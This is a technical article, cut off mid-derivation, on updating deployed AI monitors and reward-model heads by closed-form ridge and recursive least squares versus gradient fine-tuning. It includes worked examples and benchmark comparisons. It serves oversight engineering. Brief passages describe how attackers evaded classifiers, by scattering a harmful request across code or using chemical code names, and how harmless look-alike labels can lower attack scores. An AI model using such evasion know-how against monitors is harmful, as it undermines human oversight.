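# Updating deployed monitors and reward heads: closed-form updates compared with gradient fine-tuning

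## What is being updated, and what would make an update predictable and auditable

An oversight model scores or flags another AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states. Companies that offer language models to the public use oversight models to catch requests for help with things like cyberattacks, and developers use them during training to reward good answers. An oversight model learns from labelled examples, and its developer has to change it when those examples turn out to be wrong or out of date. The developer can retrain it by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train nearly all modern AI. For the last layer, the developer can instead use a formula that gives the new weights directly.

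The question is whether closed-form updates are easier to predict, undo and check than gradient fine-tuning. No published experiment appears to compare the two methods on a deployed oversight model by all three criteria, so most of the evidence comes from related work in control theory, continual learning (training on data that keep arriving) and unlearning (removing the influence of particular data), and from studies of small monitors.

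### Probes and reward models

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether an exchange is harmful. The language model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at the same monitoring task, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Probes are also used in deployed systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For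 Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put others into Gemini.

A recent example is the Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) present in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. As Reflection AI's Beam model runs, the probe gives every token a harm score between 0 and 1 and flags the conversation at the first token whose score passes a threshold. The developers set this threshold so that the probe flags at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

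A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to give better ones. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design, a language model with a small linear layer on top called the reward head. The head turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. The labels usually record which of two answers to the same prompt someone picked, and training pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's.

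For all their differences, a linear probe and a reward model compute their scores in the same way:

s(x) = w·φ(x) + b

φ(x) stands for the features, the numbers that a network computes for an input x. The head multiplies each feature by its weight in w, then adds the products and the constant b. A probe usually then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If the developer doesn't change the network, the features are frozen. The same input always produces the same numbers, so the developer can compute them once and store them. The Iris probe fits this description only partly, because a learned feature map and a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, sit between Beam's activations and the linear head. Freezing its features would mean freezing those parts too.

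Each version of the probe includes its threshold as well as its weights w. A new head with the old threshold may flag a different share of harmless traffic, so whoever replaces w has to check the threshold again.

### Why deployed versions have to change

Attackers find new methods. Anthropic's first classifiers held up well until further testing exposed two weaknesses. In one kind of attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces of a codebase and asks the model to reassemble it. In the other, the model writes about dangerous chemicals under code names such as "food flavorings". Anthropic replaced the two classifiers, which each saw one side of a conversation, with one that sees both. New head weights, however they are computed, can't make up for a classifier seeing only one side. But many new forms of misuse do show up in the existing features, and updating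 the head with new labels may be enough to catch those.

Labels can also be wrong. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results on their jailbreak data. The risk grows when a model does the labelling. For the Iris probe, a language model divided conversations into passages and judged each one by working through a fixed graph of questions about the company's cyber policy, which produced more than a million labelled passages. As a safeguard, a passage gets a label only if every reachable path through the graph leads to the same verdict, but a badly worded question would still put the same mistake into many labels.

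In the same example, if Reflection AI changes its policy on what separates a legitimate penetration test from an attack, some of the labels flip, but the conversations and Beam's activations stay the same.

Finally, the model that a probe monitors can change. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes and then updated the models. He measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Storing the model's weights at lower precision lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast on a test of refusals. This problem differs from a wrong label or a new policy because the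 model's features have changed, so the stored features no longer describe the deployed model.

### Predict, roll back, audit

An update can pass or fail three tests.

An update is predictable if the developer can compute, before release, how the scores will change. In a sense every update is, since the developer can run any candidate version over stored conversations. But if the network has changed, every conversation has to go through the whole network again. If the features are frozen, the developer can compute the change from the stored features and the old and new heads. When weights w′ and constant b′ replace w and b, the score of x changes by (w′ − w)·φ(x) + (b′ − b). This takes very little time even for a large archive, whatever method produced the new head.

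A developer may need to *roll back* a whole update or just one bad batch within it. Removing the whole update is easy with any update method if someone kept the old file. Removing a single batch is harder. Suppose a contractor misreads the policy on Monday and supplies forty wrong labels, then good labels arrive from Tuesday to Friday. Restoring Sunday's file also discards the updates from the four good days. If the developer used gradient steps, Tuesday's steps began from weights that Monday's labels had already shifted, so subtracting Monday's steps does not in general give the model that would have existed without Monday's labels.

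An update is auditable if an outsider can recompute the new weights from a record of the old version, the features and labels used, and the settings. The recomputed weights should match the deployed ones to within rounding error. A match establishes that the deployed head came from those data by that procedure. It does not establish that the labels were good, because a head fitted to biased labels can be reproduced just as accurately.

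### Two choices that people run together

Gradient fine-tuning changes weights in many small steps. The developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. For each batch of examples, software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the standard form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each batch is a random sample of the data. The result can depend on the starting weights, the step size, the order of the batches and when training stops. Developers normally stop early. Lambert notes that reward models usually get a single pass through the data, because more passes tend to overfit.

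Choosing between a closed-form update and fine-tuning involves two separate choices, which weights change and how the developer computes the change, and together these give four cases.

| Case | Features after the update | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Head only, by formula | Unchanged | Features, labels and the penalty on large weights |
| Head only, by gradient steps | Unchanged | The loss and the data, if the loss has one minimum and the run reaches it; otherwise also the start, the step size and the stopping point |
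| Whole network, by formula | Changed from the edited layer onwards | A separate local target for each edited layer |
| Whole network, by gradient steps | Changed | Data, start, step size, batch order and stopping point |

ArmoRM is a reward model whose linear outputs were fitted by formula. To build it, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024) froze the network of an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and saved its features to disk. They then fitted linear outputs for 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, with an ordinary linear-regression solver on a CPU. The finished model scored 89.0 on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a standard reward model of the same size. That gain is not evidence for the formula itself, because ArmoRM also had richer labels and a second component,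 a small network that weighs the 19 scores against each other. That network was trained by gradient descent, so only part of the final score has a closed form.

Multi-Head ProbeRM, a similar design from November 2026, combines the two gradient cases. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first adapted a language model by gradient descent on 95,017 preference pairs, which changed its features. Then they froze it and trained five linear heads on 18,800 responses, again by gradient descent. In this second stage, the weights start at zero and every step uses all the data, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights or a random batch order. An outsider with the features, the labels and the settings could in principle repeat the run and get the same heads, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Gradient training of a head can therefore pass the audit test if the developer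 designs it that way. The Gemini probes also trained on all the data at every step, but from random starting weights, and Kramár and colleagues got probes of noticeably different quality from 100 different starts, especially with non-linear designs.

Closed-form formulas for updating weights deeper in the network come mostly from knowledge editing, where researchers rewrite single facts in a language model. The edited models are not oversight models, but they show how such formulas work outside the head. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, applied an exact least-squares update to one linear map inside a language model and kept it stable over 10,000 edits. The update is exact for that map's inputs and outputs, but the equation doesn't cover how the altered outputs affect the rest of the network.

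In *DOW-KE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured that gap for a method that edits several layers in turn. About a third of the distance to the intended internal state remained after the last layer. Part of this shortfall arose because each layer's least-squares solution balances the edit against preserving other knowledge. The rest arose because later layers diluted and distorted the change. Their remedy was to backpropagate through the whole model, which amounts to giving up the closed form.

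In *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization*, Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches, training the body of a network by SGD and recomputing the last layer by formula as they went. For any fixed body, the last layer has an exact best solution. They proved that when the body is trained too, the problem is no longer convex, and training can settle at suboptimal points. They also proved that the method reaches an optimal solution in an idealised limit, where the network is infinitely wide and training runs in continuous time. In a finite network, the formula is exact only for the head, given the body's current features.

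### The same head by either route

Within the head-only cases, the two routes are closer than they look. Take ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Let S hold the sums over the data of products between features, and G the sums of products between features and labels. With a penalty of strength α > 0, the best head is

ŵ = (S + αI)⁻¹G

where I is the identity matrix. Gradient descent on the same objective repeats the step

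w ← w − η[(S + αI)w − G]

with step size η. At ŵ the bracket is zero, so the weights stop moving there. Anywhere else, each step multiplies the remaining error w − ŵ by the matrix I − η(S + αI), and if η is small enough this shrinks the error in every direction. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) give the derivation in *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models*. There is one minimum, and neither the starting weights nor the step size affects where it lies.

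Gradient descent can take thousands of steps to approach the formula's solution. Suppose the squared features in the best-covered direction sum to 1,000, and α is 0.1. The step size can then be about 0.001. In a direction the data barely cover, each step removes about one ten-thousandth of the remaining error, so halving it takes some 7,000 steps. A run that stops earlier will differ from the formula mostly in these poorly covered directions, which may well be where a new and still rare kind of misuse shows up. *Post Training in Deep Learning with Last Kernel* (2016) reports a result consistent with this, in which 200 extra steps on the last layer alone moved regression networks towards the performance of the exact solution.

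Some of the benefits credited to closed-form updates therefore come from freezing the features and from having a unique optimum. With frozen features, score changes take little compute to predict, even if the head is trained by gradient descent. A unique optimum lets an outsider check a head from the data without a log of the training run. It also gives the removal of a bad batch a definite meaning: the result is the head that the remaining data would have produced. The formula's own advantages are that it reaches the optimum in one calculation, with no stopping rule to dispute, and has a recursive version that takes in new labels without going back to the old ones. A fair test would compare it with gradient descent run to convergence on the same frozen features, because a comparison with fine-tuning a whole network would overstate the formula's advantages.

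The argument also depends on squared error, which most of the systems above don't use. The Iris and Gemini probes learn from yes-or-no labels with a logistic loss, and standard reward models learn from comparisons with a closely related loss. With frozen features and a penalty on large weights, a linear head still has a single best solution under these losses, but no closed-form formula gives it.

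## Computing the new head by formula

A little calculus and one matrix identity are enough to derive both the formula for the head that minimizes squared error and the recursive version that updates the head one label at a time.

### The ridge solution and its two sums

Let x₁ to xₙ be the features of n labelled examples (x is short for φ(x) from here on), and let y₁ to yₙ be their labels, say 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The constant b can be one more weight, attached to a feature that always equals 1. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

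J(w) = Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + γ‖w‖²

where γ is the strength of the penalty, written α earlier. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2 Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀw) + 2γw = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + γI)w = Σ xᵢyᵢ. The two sums are S and G, which gives the formula from before:

w = (S + γI)⁻¹G

The inverse exists whenever γ is positive, no matter how few labels there are. Without the penalty, infinitely many heads with 4,096 features would fit 500 labels equally well.

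Every entry of S and G is a running total over the examples, and the head depends on the data only through these totals. Statisticians call them sufficient statistics. *Exemplar-Free Analytic Learning for Multi-Label Audio Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses them to update a sound classifier without keeping old recordings.

A new example adds xxᵀ to S and xy to G. As McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RanPAC*, the totals don't depend on the order in which examples arrive, provided older examples aren't discounted. Two labelling teams could each compute totals, and the developer could add them to get the head that the pooled labels would have produced. If a policy change turned one conversation's label from harmful to harmless, S would stay the same and G would change by −x.

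### One label at a time

Solving the equation from scratch takes on the order of d³ operations for d features. Recursive least squares (RLS) takes on the order of d² operations per label because it maintains the inverse, P = (S + γI)⁻¹. Engineers call P the covariance matrix.

When a label arrives, S + γI grows by xxᵀ. The Sherman-Morrison identity gives the new inverse in terms of the old one:

P′ = P − (Pxxᵀ P) / (1 + xᵀPx)

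We can check this by multiplying the right-hand side by P⁻¹ + xxᵀ. With the scalar s = xᵀPx, the product is I + xxᵀP − (1 + s)xxᵀP/(1 + s), which equals I.

The new weights w′ have to satisfy (P⁻¹ + xxᵀ)w′ = G + xy. The old weights satisfied P⁻¹w = G, so the right-hand side equals (P⁻¹ + xxᵀ)w + x(y − w·x). Multiplying both sides by P′ gives w′ = w + P′x(y − w·x), and by the identity P′x equals Px/(1 + xᵀPx). The complete update is

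e = y − w·x

k = Px / (1 + xᵀPx)

w′ = w + ke

P′ = P − kxᵀP

Here e is the current head's error on the new example, and the gain vector k sets how far each weight moves in response. After the update, the error on that example is e/(1 + xᵀPx). If earlier data already cover the direction of x well, xᵀPx is small and the new label barely changes the head. If no earlier example had any component in that direction, xᵀPx is ‖x‖²/γ, and with a small penalty γ the head's prediction for x moves nearly all the way to the new label.

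Before any data arrive, S is zero, so the recursion starts from w = 0 and P = I/γ. The pseudo-code in *GACL* (2024), an image-classification method, instead starts this matrix at γI, although the paper's own definition implies I/γ. The experiments used γ = 100, and running the pseudo-code as printed with that value would in effect apply a penalty of 0.01 instead of 100.

Gauss published the recursion in 1821, but it was mostly unused until Plackett rediscovered it in 1950. Kalman's filter of 1960 solved a broader problem, estimating a quantity that changes between noisy measurements. In *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, Peng and Vidal (2025) prove that RLS is the special case in which the quantity stays fixed. Linear models have also had a gradient-based alternative since at least 1960, when Widrow and Hoff proposed the least mean squares rule. It takes one gradient step per example and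 stores only the current weights.

The link to Kalman's filter also gives P a probabilistic meaning. Suppose each label equals w*·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², where w* is an unknown true weight vector, and that before any data arrive, each true weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/γ. Bayes' rule then gives w* a distribution with the ridge solution as its mean and σ²P as its covariance. So σ²P measures the remaining uncertainty about the weights, and σ²xᵀPx is the variance of the noise-free score w*·x.

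This reading needs some care for an oversight model, because labels of 0 and 1 don't have Gaussian noise, and one misread policy can produce many wrong labels at once, which breaks the assumption that errors are independent. The formula for P also contains the features but not the labels, so labels from two annotators who disagree about a conversation shrink P exactly as much as labels from two who agree. A small P in a direction shows that the developer has plenty of labelled data there, but those labels may still be wrong.

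### Two labels worked by hand

Suppose a toy probe has two features. The first is 1 if a conversation contains exploit code, and the second is 1 if it contains evidence of an authorised security test. (Real activations rarely have such clear meanings.) With γ = 1, the probe starts from w = (0, 0) and P = I.

Label A marks exploit code without authorisation as harmful, so x = (1, 0) and y = 1. The current score is 0, so e = 1. Px is (1, 0) and xᵀPx is 1, which makes the gain (0.5, 0). The new weights are (0.5, 0), and P becomes [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]. The uncertainty has halved for exploit code but is unchanged for authorisation, because label A carried no information about that feature.

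Label B marks exploit code in an authorised test as harmless: x = (1, 1), y = 0. The score is now 0.5, so e = −0.5. Px is (0.5, 1) and xᵀPx is 1.5, which makes the gain (0.5, 1)/2.5 = (0.2, 0.4). The new weights are

w = (0.5, 0) − 0.5 × (0.2, 0.4) = (0.4, −0.2)

and P becomes [[0.4, −0.2], [−0.2, 0.6]]. The weight on authorisation moved twice as far as the weight on exploit code, because the probe had no earlier data about it. The −0.2 off the diagonal of P means that errors in the two weights tend to offset each other: if one is too high, the other is probably too low.

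The batch formula gives the same result. The totals are S = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and G = (1, 0), so S + I = [[3, 1], [1, 2]]. Its determinant is 5 and its inverse is [[0.4, −0.2], [−0.2, 0.6]]. Multiplying this by G gives (0.4, −0.2).

Reversing the order gives the same final weights. When label B comes first, the score is already 0, so the weights stay at (0, 0), but P changes to [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]]. When label A follows, the gain is (0.4, −0.2) and the error is 1, so the weights become (0.4, −0.2). Because label B changed P, part of label A's correction goes to the authorisation weight.

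Compare Widrow and Hoff's rule with a step size of 0.5, which changes the weights by 0.5ex for each label:

| Order of labels | Weights by RLS | Weights by single gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (0.5, 0), then (0.4, −0.2) | (0.5, 0), then (0.25, −0.25) |
| B, then A | (0, 0), then (0.4, −0.2) | (0, 0), then (0.5, 0) |

When label B comes first, the gradient rule produces the same head as it would without label B. That head gives both an attack and an authorised test a score of 0.5. The RLS head gives the attack 0.4 and the authorised test 0.2.

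The difference comes from taking one step per label and then discarding the label. Gradient descent on the full ridge objective, using both labels in every step, also reaches (0.4, −0.2). With a step size of 0.5 in the gradient formula given earlier, it brings both weights within 0.001 of these values in about 25 steps.

### What "equivalent to joint training" means

Research on analytic continual learning has applied this recursion to deep networks since 2022. It usually addresses class-incremental learning, in which a classifier has to learn new categories in phases without access to the training data from earlier phases. Ordinary gradient training on each new phase tends to overwrite what the network learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

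Zhuang, Weng and colleagues (2022) started this line with *ACIL*. They trained an image network by gradient descent on half of the classes and froze it. They then expanded its features to several thousand numbers with a fixed layer of random weights, and learned the remaining classes with a version of RLS that takes in a whole phase at once. They proved that the resulting head is identical to the ridge head fitted to the data from all phases together, which is what "equivalent to joint training" means here. The equivalence holds for a given frozen network, random layer and penalty, so the result may not match a network trained end to end on all the data.

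On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ACIL's average accuracy was 66.30% when the new classes arrived in 5 phases and 66.01% when they arrived in 50. PODNet, a gradient method that also kept 20 old images per class, fell from 64.83% to 57.98%. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1.3 million training images, ACIL went from 65.34% to 64.35%. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that ACIL's small drops come from rounding. The measure may also explain part of them, because it averages the accuracy after every phase. A 50-phase run has different checkpoints from a 5-phase run, so the averages could differ even without rounding errors.

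ACIL assumes that each class appears in only one phase, but nearly every batch of a monitor's labels contains both harmful and harmless examples. *GACL* extends the proof to classes that recur. On CIFAR-100, final accuracy was 69.94% when no class was confined to a single phase, 70.31% when half were, and 69.97% when all were. The standard errors were all below 0.1 points, so the runs probably differed in something besides the split, but the effect was small. Leaving out the term for new examples of old classes lowered accuracy in the half-confined case from 70.31% to 47.30%. A developer who adds every example to S and G includes that term automatically.

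Equivalence also doesn't keep old scores fixed. In the toy example, label B lowered the attack's score from 0.5 to 0.4, although label A was correct. On CIFAR-100, ACIL's accuracy on its original classes fell by 9.0 to 9.7 points as new classes were added. Joint training would also have lowered it, since there were twice as many classes to mix up.

*SPARCL* (Hartley, Surio and colleagues, 2026) works out a simple case of this. Suppose the old data contribute s to S and g to G along one direction, so the weight in that direction is g/(s + γ). New examples with label 0 that add δ to S reduce the weight to g/(s + δ + γ). With g = 8, s = 9, γ = 1 and δ = 10, it falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A large batch of harmless conversations that resemble known attacks would lower the scores of those attacks in the same way.

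### How much the frozen features matter

McDonnell and colleagues tested several heads on a large pre-trained image network across seven benchmarks. Two of the heads allow a nearly direct comparison of the closed-form and gradient routes. One was plain ridge regression on the network's original features, and the other was a linear probe trained by gradient descent on all classes at once. The full RanPAC method adds a small gradient-trained adjustment to the network during the first phase, then freezes everything and expands the features to 10,000 with a random layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

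| Benchmark | Ridge head, original features | Gradient-trained linear probe | RanPAC | Whole network fine-tuned on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 67.6 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 54.4 | 56.6 | 61.8 | 70.8 |
| CUB (birds) | 86.8 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| OmniBenchmark | 73.1 | 78.5 | 79.9 | 83.8 |
| VTAB | 91.9 | 86.7 | 92.6 | 92.0 |
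| Cars | 62.2 | 51.7 | 77.7 | 86.9 |

The ridge head did worse than the gradient-trained probe on five benchmarks and better on two. These gaps are not evidence about the formula itself, because the probe used a different loss (cross-entropy) and may also have used a different penalty and stopping point.

Changing the features made a larger difference on most benchmarks. RanPAC beat the plain ridge head on all seven, by 15.5 points on Cars. Fine-tuning the whole network beat RanPAC on six, by 8.5 points on ImageNet-R and 9.2 on Cars. ACIL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell, from 66.30% to 52.99%, without the random expansion. *AnaCP* (2025) compares the expansion to a kernel function because the expansion lets a linear head use interactions between the original features.

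The successors have the same restriction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the method in *AL-GNN* to classify nodes in graphs such as citation networks, and they claim equivalence only for fixed features. They report a 10% improvement in average performance on one of six benchmarks and nearly 50% less training time, but they too used gradient descent to learn the network's features before freezing it. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) describes a "recursive dilemma": a frozen network can't learn new features, while updating it destroys the history that the recursion depends on. S and P summarise the numbers that the old network produced, and they can't be converted into a summary of the numbers a new network would produce.

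These benchmarks all measure classification accuracy on images, sounds or graphs. The accuracy figures don't apply to monitors or reward heads, because they depend on how well a particular network's features separate particular classes. The proof is purely algebraic, so it also holds for a monitor or reward head fitted on frozen features with squared error.

### Memory, time and rounding

With 4,096 features, a common width for the internal states of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, P has about 16.8 million entries and takes up 134 MB in double precision. S is the same size, and G has 4,096 entries per output. None of the three grows as labels accumulate.

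Storing the matrix does not always save space. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds as many numbers as the features of 4,096 examples, so a developer with fewer labeled examples than that could store all their features in less space. Zhuang and colleagues compared their matrix, which had 64 million entries, with storing 20 images per class. The images would have taken about 3 billion numbers for ImageNet but only 6.1 million for CIFAR-100.

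Doubling the number of features quadruples the size of the matrix S. At 10,000 features, S takes 381.5 MiB even in single precision, according to Voss, Hale and colleagues (2026) in *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank*. Their compressed version needed 90.7% less memory and came within 0.09 points of the full method's accuracy, but its head only approximates the joint solution. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) warn in *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* that the Sherman-Morrison update can become impractical with very many features. They chose features that are mostly zero, so each new example changes only a small block of the totals and weights.

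At 4,096 features, computing the new head takes little time. One RLS update takes about 67 million arithmetic operations. Solving the whole ridge equation takes about 23 billion, which a modern server can do in about a second or less. For a batch of a thousand labels, adding them all to S and G and solving once takes fewer operations than doing a thousand RLS updates.

Solving from the totals is also numerically safer. Peng and Vidal warn that RLS is prone to rounding errors, and that features from pre-trained networks can make these errors worse because the features vary far more in some directions than in others. Each RLS update subtracts from the previous P, so errors can build up. A developer who keeps S can periodically recompute P from it and check how far the running version has drifted.

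Keeping S also makes it easy to change the penalty. RLS uses γ only once, to set the starting matrix, whereas McDonnell and colleagues chose a new penalty after every phase by testing candidates on held-out data. In ACIL's tests on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed between 66.2% and 66.3% for penalties from 0.001 to 0.1, but fell to 51.1% with no penalty.

For an oversight head of this size that changes daily or weekly, the simplest closed-form method is therefore to keep S and G and solve again for each update. RLS gives the same head and is mainly useful when each correction has to take effect as soon as its label arrives.

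## Handling preference comparisons and yes-or-no labels

The formulas in the previous section apply only to squared error, but most probes and reward models are trained with losses designed for yes-or-no labels or comparisons. With these losses, no fixed-size summary of the old data is enough to update the head exactly.

### The two losses

A probe trained with logistic loss turns its score s into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the loss on one example is

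ℓ(w) = −y log σ(w·x) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·x))

A harmful example costs 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer a′ with probability σ(r(a) − r(a′)), where r is the reward. With a linear head, the difference in reward is w·z, where z = φ(a) − φ(a′) is the difference between the two answers' features. If the person chose a, the loss is

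ℓ(w) = −log σ(w·z)

This is the logistic loss for an example with features z and label 1, so the same mathematics covers both kinds of label. But the constant b cancels out of every comparison, so a developer who wants to flag answers below some reward needs other labels to set the threshold.

### Why the old totals are not enough

Add a penalty of (γ/2)‖w‖² to the summed loss and set the derivative to zero:

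Σ σ(w·xᵢ)xᵢ + γw = Σ yᵢxᵢ

The right-hand side is G, the same running total as in ridge regression. With squared error, the first term on the left would be Σ (w·xᵢ)xᵢ, which equals Sw, so we could compute it for any w from S without the individual examples. The sigmoid prevents this because it is nonlinear, so w can't be taken out of the sum. Huggins, Adams and Broderick (2017) note in *PASS-GLM* that the likelihood likewise doesn't split into one part that depends only on the data and another that depends only on the weights.

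According to *Testing goodness-of-fit and conditional independence with approximate co-sufficient sampling* (2020), G is a sufficient statistic for logistic regression when the features are held fixed. The developer can therefore compress the labels into G but still has to keep the features.

A small example shows that S and G don't determine the logistic weight. Suppose a probe has one feature and no constant. Dataset 1 is a single harmful example with x = 2. Dataset 2 has four examples with x = 1, two harmful and two harmless. Both have S = 4 and G = 2. With γ = 1, ridge regression gives a weight of 0.4 for both, but logistic regression gives 0.52 for dataset 1 and 0 for dataset 2. Adding more totals would only postpone the problem, since each new feature vector can add a curve of a new shape to the loss.

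Recursive least squares (RLS) fails here for a related reason. It stores the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Under squared error, an example's contribution to the Hessian never changes. Under logistic loss it is

σ(w·x)(1 − σ(w·x)) xxᵀ

The factor p(1 − p), where p is the sigmoid of the score, is 0.25 at a score of 0 but only 0.018 at a score of 4. Every update changes the weights w, which changes this factor for all the old examples, and recomputing it requires their features.

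### Keeping the formula by using squared error

One option is to code yes-or-no labels as +1 and −1 and fit them by ridge regression. For comparisons, the target is for the chosen answer to score exactly 1 above the rejected one. S and G work as before, so the developer can still predict score changes from stored features, remove a batch exactly by subtracting its totals, and let an outsider recompute the head.

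Squared error is closer to logistic loss than it may seem. Huggins and colleagues replace the logistic curve with a polynomial over a limited range of scores, from −R to R. With a quadratic, log σ(s) becomes a constant plus s/2 − cs², where c is positive and depends on R. Summing this over examples labelled ±1 and maximising it with the penalty gives

w = (1/4c) (S + (γ/2c)I)⁻¹G

The quadratic version is a ridge head with a different penalty, multiplied by a constant, so both rank inputs the same way. Huggins and colleagues found it competitive with stochastic gradient descent in speed and accuracy, including on an advertising dataset with 40 million examples and 20,000 features. A more accurate polynomial is impractical for a typical head, because degree 4 can make the approximate likelihood grow without limit, and degree 6, the next usable choice, would need about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ totals for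 4,096 features.

Squared error approximates logistic loss only within a limited range of scores. It penalises a harmful example with a score of 5 as heavily as one with a score of −3, because both are 4 away from the target of 1. The logistic loss is 0.007 for the score of 5 and 3.05 for the score of −3.

Easy examples can make a least-squares probe less accurate. Suppose a probe has one feature and a constant, with harmless examples at 0 and 1 and harmful ones at 2 and 3. Least squares without a penalty puts the boundary at 1.5. Adding an obvious, correctly labelled attack at 20 moves the boundary to 2.23, so the probe now misclassifies the harmful example at 2. A logistic head with a small penalty would hardly move, because it already gave the new example a probability of harm close to 1. Resetting the threshold would fix this case, but with many features the extreme example can also change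 the direction of the weight vector w, which changes how the probe ranks examples.

The scores aren't probabilities either, and can fall outside the range of the labels. Fitting a two-parameter logistic curve to them on held-out data often helps with both problems, but it can't correct errors in how the scores rank examples. Squared error is a more natural choice when annotators give numerical ratings, as they did for the qualities that ArmoRM scores, but this requires collecting ratings instead of choices.

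### One Newton step per label

Another option is to keep the logistic loss and approximate the recursion. *An efficient stochastic Newton algorithm for parameter estimation in logistic regressions* (2019) replaces the step size of stochastic gradient descent with a running estimate of the inverse Hessian. In the notation used for RLS, with p = σ(w·x) and a = p(1 − p), a basic version of the update is

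P′ = P − a(PxxᵀP) / (1 + a xᵀPx)

w′ = w + P′x(y − p)

Setting a to 1 and p to w·x gives RLS again. According to *An hybrid stochastic Newton algorithm for logistic regression* (2025), the newer method avoids truncation, a change to the recursion that earlier versions relied on to help guarantee convergence.

This method is approximate because it measures each example's curvature only once, when the example arrives. An example that had a score of 0 at that point keeps its curvature factor of 0.25 even if later training raises its score to 4, where the correct factor is 14 times smaller.

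The toy probe from the previous section has two labels, A (an attack) and B (an authorised test). With γ = 1, the exact logistic head is (0.069, −0.414). The recursion ends at (0.066, −0.418) if it processes A first and at (0.070, −0.414) if it processes B first. The gaps are tiny because two labels barely move the weights, but the head now depends on the order of the labels. Subtracting a bad label's curvature from the Hessian doesn't undo the label's effect on later steps.

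### Refitting on stored features

The developer can also store the features and refit the head on all the data whenever labels change. A vector of 4,096 features takes 16 KB in single precision, so a million vectors take about 16 GB. One step of Newton's method on 100,000 examples needs about 1.7 trillion multiplications, which a modern server can do in anywhere from seconds to about a minute. A few steps from the current head are usually enough.

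*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time stored features save when training reward models. With 10,000 training samples, a small neural network on stored features took 28 seconds to train on a CPU, and a set of decision trees took 8. Adapting a 2-billion-parameter language model took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. The models on stored features also varied less between runs. They matched the language-model versions on harmlessness data but did worse on helpfulness data. Neither the network nor the trees were linear, so the accuracy results don't carry over directly to a linear head.

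Refitting has no closed form, but it passes all three tests because the features are frozen and the optimum is unique. To remove a bad batch, the developer deletes it and solves again. An outsider can check the released weights without repeating the run by computing the gradient of the penalised loss at those weights. The distance from the weights to the exact solution is at most the length of that gradient divided by γ.

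### One-pass reward modelling

Refitting gets slower as comparisons accumulate, which matters if a reward model has to learn continuously. *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for systems that choose actions and get yes-or-no feedback. Its method replaces all past losses with a single quadratic centred on the current weights and keeps the exact loss only for the newest example. Each update still needs a small iterative optimisation.

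Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed that inner loop for reward models in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*. The paper, on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), appeared at NeurIPS as *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*. They use a form of online mirror descent in which each step trades off the loss on the new example against the distance from the old weights. The distance counts for more in directions that earlier data cover well.

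Let Hₜ be the accumulated Hessian before comparison t, starting from γI. The algorithm first computes the gradient at the current weights:

g = (σ(wₜ·z) − y)z

It then adds the new comparison's curvature, multiplied by the step size η, and takes a step:

H̃ = Hₜ + η σ′(wₜ·z) zzᵀ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η H̃⁻¹g

where σ′ = σ(1 − σ). If the result falls outside a permitted set of weights, the algorithm moves it to the nearest permitted point, with distance measured by H̃. Finally, it stores the comparison's curvature at the *new* weights:

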